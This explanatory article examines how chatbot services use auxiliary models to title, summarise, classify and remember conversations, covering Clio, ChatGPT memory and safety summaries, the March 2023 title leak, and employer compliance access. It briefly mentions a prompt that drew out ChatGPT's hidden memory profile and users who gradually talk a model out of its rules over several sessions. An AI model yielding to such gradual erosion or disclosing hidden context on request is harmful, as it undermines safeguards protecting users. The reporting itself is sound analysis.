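# Automatic titles, summaries and labels of chatbot conversations as a form of monitoring

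## How AI services title, summarise and classify conversations

Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer users with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. They usually also use auxiliary models, which process a conversation for some purpose other than answering the user. An auxiliary model may be a separate model or a further call to the same one. It might title the chat for the sidebar, summarise it, sort it by topic, score it for danger or pick out facts about the user for later. Its output may be only a digit or a few words, and the user often never sees it, but it can affect whether an employee ever opens the conversation.

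Much of this work supports ordinary use of the chat service. Open WebUI's *Task Models*, a manual page for an open-source chat interface, lists the background calls that the software makes in addition to generating the answer. These calls produce titles, tags, suggested follow-up questions, autocompletions, search queries and summaries of older messages. Other auxiliary models look for users who may be planning violence or may harm themselves. The techniques overlap heavily, and a title or summary that a model wrote to help a user find an old chat becomes a monitoring record once somebody else reads it to monitor the user.

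### One conversation, six descriptions

Suppose a user is writing a novel and asks how many of her sleeping pills a character would have to take to not wake up. The user never types the word "overdose". The model gives a cautious answer. Twenty minutes later, in the same chat, the user pastes in a CV and asks for help tightening it for a job in publishing. This conversation and the outputs that follow are invented to illustrate real procedures.

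The title comes first, early in the conversation. In the chat tool that Hasura describes in *Chat Titles*, the sidebar initially shows the opening words of the user's first message. After one exchange, a model receives that message and the assistant's reply and writes a title of at most seven words, which the user can edit. For the novelist, it might write "Sleeping pill overdose in a novel" or "Sleeping pill overdose effects", which leaves out the novel. Neither title mentions the CV because it had not come up yet.

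A conversation summary is a machine-written sentence or paragraph saying what one conversation was about. Anthropic produces them in bulk with Clio, its system for summarising and clustering Claude conversations, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. For every conversation, Clio answers a set of questions that Anthropic calls facets, such as what the user asked for, in which language and over how many turns. The instructions limit written answers to two sentences and forbid names and other identifying details. A good summary of the invented chat would be "The user asked about the effects of a sleeping pill overdose for a novel, then for help with a CV." This omits the wording, the tone and the model's caution but keeps both requests. Some summaries are less complete. When Anthropic researchers Tamkin, McCain and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand for *Clio* (2024), the main failure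 was in long chats on several subjects, where the model sometimes left out part of what the user had asked. It typically kept the more harmful requests, so a summary that omitted one of the novelist's requests would probably omit the CV.

A label is a category or score that a model assigns to a message, a conversation or a user. A classifier is a model that assigns labels from a set that somebody has drawn up beforehand. The novelist's chat could reasonably go under creative writing, health or job applications, but a system that allows only one label per conversation would keep just one of the three.

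Safety scores reduce a conversation further, to a single digit with no reason attached. Clio's 2024 prompt used a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning a conversation was, and gave "potential self-harm or harmful ideation" as an example of a 4. A model that gives weight to the novel might return a 1, and one that does not might return a 4. Once a service turns such a score into a flag, a label that marks a message, conversation or account as a possible safety or policy problem, the next person to look may see "self-harm" before seeing anything about a plot. The CV could also be flagged. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because those documents, like attempts to track or target somebody, are full of personal details.

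Clio converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters, and passes a sample from each cluster to a model that writes a name and a two-sentence description. Our novelist's conversation might be counted under "Research medical details for fiction" or "Ask about dangerous doses of medication". Clio places each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics.

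The last kind of description, a memory profile, remains in use after the chat ends. It is a machine-written description of a user, drawn from past chats and given to the model in new ones. (OpenAI's safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk, work in a similar way for a narrower purpose.) An entry such as "User is writing a novel and looking for work in publishing" would be fair, but "User is interested in sleeping pills" would be misleading, and similar mistakes do occur. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European law and donated it. A model acting as judge rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's own words and another 14% as reasonable inferences. It found weak support or none for the other 9%, in some cases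 only because it could not see a file the user had uploaded. Among the weak entries, "Give me bands like Nirvana" had become "User likes Nirvana". Another user had asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation "to something more interesting", and the memory recorded a new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. That request reads like work on a fictional character, though the paper does not identify it as one.

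### Why the work often goes to smaller models

Services use small models for these tasks mostly to save money and time. By default, Open WebUI uses the chat's own model for background tasks, but its manual advises administrators to switch to a small, fast model that does not reason at length before answering. A reasoning model can spend seconds on a three-word title, and the operator pays for the reasoning. The model can also use up its output allowance on reasoning, so that the title is cut off. Anthropic likewise uses a model from its small Haiku class to write one-line status summaries in Claude Code, its programming agent. These summaries let users follow several sessions without opening the transcripts. Claude Code also summarises earlier conversations while the user is idle, and Anthropic says such background work typically costs under four cents a session.

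Clio uses a small model to read every conversation and a larger one to name and arrange the clusters. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues calculated a cost of $48.81 for an example run over 100,000 conversations. The small model accounted for $45 of this, and the larger one for less than $4 because it was given only samples of the summaries.

Safety work has a similar structure, but the model that needs more computing power comes second because it handles the doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces two open models for safety classification, describes the company's own practice. For subjects such as self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out anything that may be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. During some product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

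The model that describes a user is often weaker than the one the user has been talking to, so the quality of the answers is a poor guide to the quality of the labels. A small model can still be accurate, however. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its reasoning models at the narrow task of sorting content.

### Two ways of being wrong

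A false positive is a harmless case that a classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. If 10 of 100 conversations are harmful and a classifier flags 12, of which 8 are harmful, it has produced 4 false positives and 2 false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

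Operators can raise recall by accepting lower precision. If they lower the threshold until the classifier flags 30 conversations, it may catch all 10 harmful ones. Recall is then 100%, but precision has dropped to 33%, and 20 harmless conversations are flagged, quite possibly including the novelist's. OpenAI's system for self-harm accepts this loss of precision at the first stage and relies on the second to correct it. Suppose the reviewing model clears 18 of the 20 harmless conversations and wrongly clears 1 of the harmful ones. Of the 11 remaining flags, 9 are right, which gives a precision of 82% and a recall of 90%. Anthropic says Clio's naming prompts also "bias the tool toward recall over precision". This bias stays in the output when no second check follows.

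Companies often publish a single figure that merges the two, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

OpenAI's technical report on the gpt-oss-safeguard models gives F1 scores of about 76% to 83% for six of its models on two public test sets. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 80%, but so does one that catches every harmful case while a third of its flags are wrong, or one that makes no wrong flags but misses a third of the harmful cases. The chance that a flag on a person's account is wrong therefore differs greatly between classifiers with the same score. Precision also falls as harmful cases become rarer in the traffic, even if the classifier stays the same, so a test score does not carry over directly to a live service.

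### Why a summary can reveal more than the transcript

A transcript contains everything in its summary and more, but its length protects people because reading it is tedious. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* (2026) that spying on conversations stayed small because somebody had to listen and make sense of them. A person who spent one minute on each of the 100,000 conversations in Clio's costing would need about 1,700 hours, while the models processed them for less than $50. Schneier writes that such tools make old conversations searchable in bulk, so an investigator can find out who discussed a subject last month without having a suspect in mind.

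Summaries also put different people's words into a common vocabulary. A keyword search for "overdose" would miss the novelist's own messages but find the title and summary, because a model has categorised the scene as an overdose.

A summary also states a conclusion about the user, whereas someone reading the transcript can judge what the user wrote and how seriously they meant it. Dash and colleagues quote one memory entry which records that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The profile presents this as a plain fact about a named person, whatever the original remark was like. The researchers found psychological information, mostly wishes and goals, in 52% of the entries, and personal data as European law defines it in 28%.

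Tamkin and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same technology. They argue that if a model reads the conversations, employees do not have to, and the model can leave out names. Both arguments seem right, because machine summaries protect users from employees who would otherwise browse their transcripts but expose them to anyone who can query the summaries of a whole population. How dangerous that exposure is depends largely on whether the query results can be traced to a person.

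### From a description to an account

Account-linked output is a summary or label that staff can trace back to the account it came from. Aggregate output describes a group of conversations and is not meant to be traceable to anyone. Titles and memory entries must be linked to an account so that the service can show them to the right user, but linking clusters to accounts is a choice. In research runs, Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and outside researchers receive only categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that this privacy makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody can check a category against the underlying conversations. In safety runs, Anthropic removes the minimum sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a result to individual accounts.

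The same two sentences about the novelist can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on who reads them and whether that reader can trace them to the account. It also matters how often such text is wrong and in which direction, how long the service keeps it, and whether it triggers nothing, a changed answer, a human review, a closed account or a call to the police. These factors can vary independently. An accurate title can stay in the sidebar for years and trigger nothing, while a mistaken flag that lasts a day may be enough to lead a stranger to read the transcript. Companies document some of these points, but for the rest the evidence is allegation or inference from how a product behaves.

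### Oversight, and what is hidden about it

Oversight ordinarily means that someone checks conduct against rules and can intervene. Safety classifiers backed by reviewers fit that description. A titling model does not check conduct, but it produces a short description of every chat, stored by account, that would be very convenient for later oversight.

In the strictest sense, these outputs are "hidden" when the company has not disclosed the system at all. Outsiders cannot count such systems because they learn of one only when it leaks, comes up in a lawsuit or is made public by its owner. Tamkin and colleagues published Clio for the sake of user trust, "rather than building and not disclosing the system". They withheld one setting, the number of clusters Clio forms for a given amount of data, because an abuser could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic would escape notice. That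 is a fair reason to keep a threshold secret, but a much weaker reason to conceal that monitoring takes place.

Other processing is disclosed only where few users are likely to look. Anthropic's public help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company analyses conversations in aggregate, but a person asking a chatbot about sleeping pills has no particular reason to open it.

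Users can see some of this monitoring, such as the chat titles in the sidebar, but do not recognise it as monitoring. ChatGPT's users can read and delete their saved memories, but in the data that Dash and colleagues studied, 96% of these memories were created without any detectable request from the user. In Open WebUI, users see the titles of their own chats, but the administrator chooses the model that writes them and can rewrite its instructions.

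## Conversation titles and the ChatGPT leak of March 2023

Chat software usually titles a conversation by sending a request that the user never typed. When the novelist asks about sleeping pills, the program sends her message to the main model for an answer. It then sends a second, much smaller request containing the opening exchange and an instruction to name it, and stores the reply as the chat's title. According to Agora's *Title Generation*, a manual page for one such program, the titling request runs only once per conversation.

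OpenAI's help pages on shared links and temporary chats do not describe the model or the instructions behind ChatGPT's titles, so the best guide is software whose makers publish these details. LibreChat is an open-source interface that lets an organisation offer models from several companies. Its standard instruction to the model, printed in LibreChat's *Shared Endpoint Settings*, is to identify the language and then write a "concise title in the detected language" of at most five words. LibreChat used to wait for the answer before requesting a title. By default it now sends the request as soon as the user submits the first message, so the title appears within a second or two and is based on that message alone.

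The titling request may also go to a company the user does not expect. An administrator can have LibreChat send titling to a different provider, and the manual gives the example of Anthropic's models naming chats held with OpenAI's. The novelist's question would then reach two companies, although she might know of only one. In Open WebUI, operators can install filters that log messages or remove sensitive details, but these filters do not run on background calls. If a law firm relied on one to remove clients' names, the titling request could still contain them.

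### How titles go wrong

A title written after one exchange goes out of date when the conversation moves on, as the novelist's does once she pastes in her CV. *Session Title Design*, an engineering document for Alibaba's programming agent Qwen Code, warns that titling from the start "locks in the opening framing". To avoid this, the engineers give the titling model the last 1,000 characters of the dialogue. However, Qwen Code requests a title after the first reply and stops once it has one, so at that point those characters still come from the opening exchange. The change mainly helps users who later type a command to get a new title. The engineers decided against automatic updates because titles that changed silently would confuse people looking through their history.

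With their method, a first answer of more than 1,000 characters fills the whole extract, so the titling model gets none of the user's own words. The novelist's chat might then get a title about crisis helplines, since a cautious answer could well end with one.

The word limit causes a different kind of error. A five-word title has no room to mention the novel, the character and the dose of sleeping pills, so the model has to choose what to include. Under Qwen Code's instructions, the model should be specific about the user's goal and avoid vague names such as "Help request". Specific titles make old chats easier to find, but they commit the model to one reading and rule out a vague title, which would have best protected the novelist's privacy.

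Short titles also tend to turn questions into statements. In 2024 the titling prompt in the open-source chat interface from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, specified four words or fewer and included examples for the model to copy. In one example, "How to make a great cheesecake?" becomes "Cheesecake recipe". In another, a user asks for the chatbot's favourite film and the title is "Favorite movie", which doesn't show whose favourite it is. That matters little for a film, but "Would going bankrupt affect my visa?" could just as easily become "Bankruptcy and visa problems", which reads as though the user had both.

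Sometimes the titling model's reply does not have the required format, and Open WebUI instead names the chat after the user's entire first message. This title loses nothing through paraphrase, but it shows the whole question in the sidebar.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often chat titles mislead. The closest study, *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models* (2026), tested models that wrote titles from the abstracts of papers. The researchers read a few of these titles and noticed no invented content. Chats are probably harder to title, since an abstract is a finished text on one subject.

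The study also illustrates why automatic scoring would not be enough to judge chat titles. The scores depended on how many words a title shared with the paper's original title. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote a title that captured the paper well but scored below a model trained specially for the task, because it used new words. A chat has no original title to compare with. A check for invented content would also pass "Sleeping pill overdose effects", which contains nothing false and misleads only by leaving out the novel.

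### The leak

On Monday, 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their chat history. They posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter, and ITPro's *ChatGPT privacy flaw exposes users’ chatbot interactions* describes unfamiliar subjects and titles in other languages. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and published a technical explanation later that week.

The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache, a fast temporary store they used to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. On each connection, a server put a request in one queue, took the response from another and then released the connection for someone else's request. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before taking the response, the response stayed in the queue, and the server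 could return it for the next request on that connection.

Suppose a server requests Ana's list of chats from the cache, then cancels the request before reading the reply. Ben's request for his own list goes out over the same connection and brings back Ana's. Usually the leftover data was the wrong type for the new request, and the user got an error message. In this example, both requests are for the same type of data, so the software accepts the reply and Ben sees Ana's titles in his sidebar.

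At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in such cancellations. Each connection then had a small chance of returning somebody else's data. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to patch it and added checks that cached data matches the user requesting it. It restored ChatGPT first, then the history feature, with a few hours of history missing.

OpenAI said that, as well as titles, the first message of a new conversation could have appeared in another person's history if both users were active at about the same time. It did not say how many people's titles or messages strangers saw.

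OpenAI was more precise about a separate exposure of payment data, which it discovered while investigating the same bug. This may have affected 1.2% of subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day. Some subscription confirmation emails went to the wrong people, showing them another customer's card type and last four digits. Subscribers who opened their subscription management page could also have seen another user's name, email address, payment address and card expiry date. Full card numbers did not leak, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached someone else.

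OpenAI's account does not mention names appearing beside the leaked titles, so a stranger who saw "Sleeping pill overdose effects" would apparently have learned only that some user had asked about it. This limited the harm, except where the title itself included a name or an employer. The payment data did identify people, but it revealed nothing about their chats.

### What a title discloses to somebody who knows the user

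Someone who sees chat titles on a relative's phone or a family computer usually knows whose chats they are. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His father searched Adam's iPhone for an explanation and saw a chat titled "Hanging Safety Concerns" in the ChatGPT app, according to a New York Times article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same title on the day the article appeared. The father opened the chat and found that his son had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. The title had shown the subject, but not how long the conversations had gone on or how much danger Adam was in.

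A list of titles can disclose more than any one of them. Someone who sees "Early pregnancy symptoms", "Clinic opening hours" and "Sick leave without a note" in one week's history may infer something that the user may never have typed. The inference may also be wrong, for example if the user was asking for a friend.

### From the sidebar to search engines, employers and courts

A shared link to a ChatGPT conversation includes the conversation's title. OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link* explains that the user can change the title in the sharing window, though a user in a hurry may well keep the automatic one.

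In 2025 many of these pages became public in a way their creators had not expected. ChatGPT's sharing window had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note in smaller text that this allowed the chat to appear in web searches. Willison (2025) argued in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* that "discoverable" is jargon, and that users could reasonably assume the option meant something else because so few people would want a private chat to appear in Google. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI removed the option and began working to remove the pages from search engines after the magazine Fast Company found thousands of conversations in Google's results.

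Search engines had also indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). In July 2026, Reddit users found that a certain Google search produced a long list of shared Claude chats, some reportedly containing names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. In *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said that it does not give search engines directories of shared chats and that users had made this content public themselves. The chats soon disappeared from that search, but many of the links still worked.

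These reports concern whole transcripts, which reveal much more than titles do. But a title can make a transcript easier to find, because search engines commonly use a page's title as the heading of the result. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* now says that shared pages are not intended for indexing, but that this does not make them private. It also warns that the title of a shared scheduled task, an instruction for ChatGPT to carry out later, may appear in the link preview, where recipients in a messaging app could read it without opening the link.

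The title also appears in the data that ChatGPT users can download about themselves. For each conversation shared by link, the file lists two identification numbers, an anonymity setting and the title, the only one of the four that describes what the chat was about.

Employers can link chat titles to individual employees. Anthropic's *List chats* documents an interface through which an organisation's compliance software can retrieve up to 1,000 chat records at a time, or only those of up to ten chosen employees. Each record includes the chat's title, the employee's email address, the times the chat was created and last updated, and a link for viewing it. Records also have a field for the time of deletion, which implies that a chat can stay on the employer's list after the employee has deleted it.

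Claude's audit logs, which record events such as sign-ins and file uploads, are supposed to disclose less. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* states that exported logs leave out chat titles and content, but it also lists the new name among the details recorded when somebody renames a conversation. Anthropic does not reconcile the two statements. Taken literally, they could mean that a log omits the automatically generated title but includes the one an employee typed to replace it.

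OpenAI offers its Enterprise and Edu customers a similar service, which supplies logs and other chat data to their tools for legal discovery and security monitoring. Only logged-in customers can read the detailed documentation, so outsiders cannot use it to check how the service handles titles.

Titles also reach courts. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one case, a teenager was suing several social media companies, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. Lawyers who have an entire history need the titles only to find particular conversations. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, though, the anonymous plaintiff Doe (2026) cites as evidence a title obtained without OpenAI having to hand anything over. According to the plaintiff's declaration, another ChatGPT user generated false psychological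 reports about Doe, distributed them to Doe's friends and colleagues, and sent Doe a screenshot of his account that showed the title of one of his conversations.

Temporary chats avoid some of this exposure. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that they stay out of the user's history unless the user saves them, which turns them into regular chats. OpenAI may still keep a copy for a limited time for safety purposes, and eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve it through their compliance service. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Claude's incognito chats also stay out of the history but remain available to an organisation through its data exports and, on Enterprise plans, the compliance interface. Neither company says whether its software gives these chats a title. Anthropic's compliance records have a name field for every chat, but the documentation does not say what that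 field contains for incognito chats.

### Whether titles feed safety systems

No provider appears to have said that it uses titles to detect dangerous or prohibited conversations. OpenAI's pages on sharing and temporary chats do not mention such a use, and neither do Anthropic's on incognito chats, audit logs and compliance records. The open-source manuals treat titles as a way to find old chats, and Qwen's engineers call them "cosmetic metadata". These omissions are only weak evidence against such a use, since a company would be unlikely to list the inputs to its classifiers on a help page about sharing.

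The technical reasons for doubting it are stronger. A safety model that can read the transcript gains almost nothing from a five-word title based on how the chat began. If a chat opened with a cake recipe and turned into a plan to hurt somebody, its title would still be about cake. Many programs also let users rename their chats, so anybody with something to hide could defeat a title-based system in a few seconds. Titles wouldn't save much money either, given how little Clio's summaries of whole conversations cost.

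Anthropic says it deletes incognito chats within 30 days "unless flagged as a Usage Policy violation", so its flagging covers conversations that never appear in the user's history, whether or not they have a title.

A title might still be useful after a classifier has run, for instance at the top of a case that a human reviewer opens, though none of this documentation mentions this use. Titles are more obviously useful to people who have no classifier and too little time to read transcripts. A manager with a list of 1,000 chats, each with the employee's address beside it, would probably use the titles to choose which to open.

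## Summaries that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next

A title stays with its conversation, but ChatGPT also carries two kinds of machine-written text into a user's later conversations. The memory profile helps it personalise its replies, and safety summaries alert it to signs of serious risk in the user's earlier chats. Both can draw on the same conversation. If the novelist returns a week later, ChatGPT might use her profile to ask how the book is going, while a safety summary might lead it to treat her next question about medication as a warning sign.

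### What Willison found in his profile

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's original memory feature in 2024. The model wrote short notes during a chat, and the software supplied them to the model in later chats. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended memory to all of a user's past chats, at first only for paying subscribers.

Soon afterwards, the software developer Simon Willison gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to add a pelican costume. The picture also had a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) also describes his having to repeat an experiment in which a model guessed where a photo was taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the location.

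To find out what the model was receiving, Willison used a prompt that asks for all text under four headings: "Assistant Response Preferences", "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights", "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". The reply has 39 numbered entries, and he posted it in full on GitHub (simonw, 2025).

In the entries on preferences, ChatGPT draws conclusions about his temperament from how he worked, for example that he appreciates humour but not exaggeration. The entries on past topics cover his interests, from database design to gerrymandering, and his level of expertise, describing him as well informed about political systems. The "insights" include his job, business, town and hobbies, often with the months in which he discussed them. One describes him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", a conclusion based partly on jokes and fictional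 scenarios.

The metadata covers Willison's phone, his app version, the age of his account and how often he used each model. It also includes labels for his last 121 messages. ChatGPT's reply lists 35 of them as requests to create an image. It lists 30 as "good interaction quality" and 9 as "bad interaction quality", and the other 82 had neither quality label. It is unclear from the reply what made an interaction bad. Willison might have been rude, or ChatGPT might have misunderstood him. A company has good reason to count its chatbot's failures, so the label may not have been a judgement of Willison, but the model apparently received it in a list of facts about him.

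ChatGPT generated all of this text when Willison asked for it, and a model can misquote its instructions or make things up. Still, the profile was probably mostly genuine, because Willison recognised his own interests in it and the model could hardly have guessed details like the exact build of his app. Johann Rehberger, who investigated the feature separately, also concluded that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of past conversations and adds it to each new chat. But the reply lists Willison as active on "2 days in the last 1 day", which is impossible. Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* quotes the profile and warns of "intimate surveillance". In the comments, one reader who tried the prompt found several conversations misdated, one by a year. By mid-July 2025 another reader was getting a refusal that described these sections as internal notes, so outsiders may have lost even this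 unreliable way of checking.

Willison thought the model had chosen fairly well what to keep, and that the occasional silly conversation counted for less than he had feared. He objected mainly to losing control. He had been able to read and delete the old notes, but the new summary entered his chats without his seeing it or choosing what went in. He could only turn the feature off or archive the chats he wanted it to ignore. In August 2025, OpenAI added a setting he had asked for, which keeps memory within a single project. This let him keep his work separate from his chats about pelicans, but it didn't show him the text the model received.

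Microsoft had faced a similar problem with its search engine, Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, whom Willison quotes, recalled that the team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but then hid the profiles because people objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". The model presumably went on using the hidden descriptions.

### The 2026 update and its summary page

In June 2026, OpenAI began to roll out a memory system that does more of this work in the background. A process it calls "dreaming" reviews many past chats and keeps updating what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* dates the first version to April 2025, so Willison's profile was probably an early product of it. The new version is supposed to be better at keeping memories current as time passes. In OpenAI's example, the memory that a user plans to visit Singapore in July is changed after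 the trip to say that the user went. If the user had cancelled without telling ChatGPT, this kind of update could record a trip that never happened.

Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports OpenAI's comparison of the new system with the 2025 version on three abilities. Recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances change from 52.2% to 75.1%. These tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what people have told it, not how often the profile contains something that the user never said or would dispute.

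The update added a page where users can read a summary of their memories, enter corrections and mark subjects with "Don't mention this again". This meets part of Willison's objection. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, calls the summary "a high-level view" that may omit details, including any that are "unsuitable for the summary". OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. ChatGPT can also list the past chats, files and memories used in a personalised reply, though this list may also be incomplete. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions labels for interaction quality, so users can't tell whether ChatGPT still has them.

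"Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the source. To remove all mention of the sleeping pills, the novelist would have to delete the original chat, any saved memory that came from it, the matching text in the summary, and any file or connected app that contained the same information. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

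Independent testing suggests that ChatGPT stores many personal details that users cannot see. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people, gave them 83 kinds of personal details, such as age, illnesses and finances, and had software chat in their names with five AI services. In one set of chats, the invented users mentioned these details without asking the service to remember them. The researchers then inspected the visible memory and questioned the service about the users. They found that ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 kinds of details, but its visible memory showed only 33.

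After the researchers deleted everything, direct questions to ChatGPT still drew out personal details 26.7% of the time, including a history of ulcerative colitis. They had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely. But they tested only two invented people, which is a small sample. The tests also ran in June and July 2026, while OpenAI was still rolling out the new system, so the figures may not describe the version people use now.

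### How Claude's memory differs

ChatGPT automatically added its profile of the user to every chat, whereas Claude started each chat without one when Willison examined its memory in September 2025. If the user asked about an earlier discussion, Claude searched the text of past conversations, and the search appeared in the chat as a tool call, a record that the model had used another program. Willison preferred this because he could see when Claude was using old material.

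The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic announced an automatic memory for business customers that same week, and according to Syracuse University it extended persistent memory to all users in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, searches of past chats still appear as tool calls, while the automatic memory is a list of topics that users can open, edit and delete. Anthropic says users can see exactly what Claude remembers, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about its summary page. Jarin and colleagues' results come fairly close to supporting this claim, though they may have tested an older version of the feature. They found 26 stored attributes, 21 of them in the visible memory, and after deletion direct questions drew out details only 0.6% of the time.

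Claude also leaves health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them. Under a similar rule in OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was not supposed to store sensitive information unless the user asked. But of the 65 people in Dash and colleagues' study whose data contained any memories, 35% had health information saved in them. OpenAI now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

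### How safety summaries work

OpenAI announced safety summaries on 14 May 2026, three weeks before the memory update. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an unnamed model trained for safety reasoning writes these factual notes. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

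OpenAI has not published the threshold at which the model writes a summary. It says only that the model does so in rare, high-risk situations, and that psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long the summary should influence ChatGPT. OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but does not give a number of days. The announcement contains no example summary, so it is unclear whether one might quote the user, mention a particular method or record how certain the model was.

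When a later request seems relevant to a serious concern, ChatGPT can use the summary to respond more cautiously, and may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Suppose the novelist's summary reads "User asked about a fatal dose of sleeping pills", and four days later she asks in a new chat how quickly a pharmacy can replace a lost prescription. The question is harmless on its own, but because of the summary ChatGPT might ask whether she is safe before it helps her get more pills. That caution could save a suicidal user's life, but a summary that mentioned the novel would have given ChatGPT a better reason to simply answer her.

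OpenAI keeps safety summaries separate from personalisation, so turning memory off does not turn them off. Even in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", ChatGPT may use information from earlier conversations for limited safety and security purposes, according to OpenAI. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say whether a safety summary can also lead to human review or to an alert through Trusted Contact, a feature that notifies a person the user has chosen.

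### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in deliberately difficult conversations that imitated high-risk situations. In long single conversations, its performance improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Those gains presumably came from new training on warning signs within a chat, since a note about earlier chats adds little when everything relevant is in the current one.

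The tests across several conversations are better evidence of the summaries' effect. The performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use the earlier context more carefully, and did not report how much of the gain came from each change.

OpenAI also did not publish the scores before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. But because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, an improvement of 52% implies that ChatGPT had previously given the safe response in at most 66% of the harm-to-others tests, or at most 48% if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests, so it had a real weakness, at least in cases this hard.

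OpenAI also assessed the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality over more than 4,000 evaluations. The model was evidently better at picking out the right subject than at describing it correctly. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries had a small flaw and scored 4, while the rest were perfect. It could also mean that about one in six was entirely wrong and the rest were perfect. The second case would be far worse for users, but the average would be about the same. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model gave the scores.

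In a further test, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries in everyday chats. Reassuringly, an unneeded summary probably won't spoil a conversation about recipes. Ambiguous requests like the novelist's are harder, because the summary is meant to change the reply, and a mistaken one would change it for no good reason. OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate for the summaries. With so many users and so few genuine emergencies, even a low rate could affect a lot of people.

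### Can a mistaken note colour later replies?

The main argument for safety summaries is that some dangers are visible only across conversations. A user might talk about despair in one chat and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medication in the next. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) lists the failure to recognise escalating risk among the known problems with chatbot memory, and describes users who gradually talk a model out of its rules over a series of sessions. A model with no record of earlier conversations cannot detect either pattern. A short note that expires also reveals less about the user than giving the model every past conversation would.

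The main danger is that a later reply will depend on a bad summary. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement indicates that ChatGPT checks the summary against the original conversation. The summary also belongs to an account, so if a family shares the account, a note about one person could affect replies to another.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) gives some idea of how much a single line about a user can affect a model's behavior. The experiment used 176 tasks that require a model to take several steps with software tools, in harmless and harmful versions. Some prompts began with a bland description of the user's job and hobbies. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that description.

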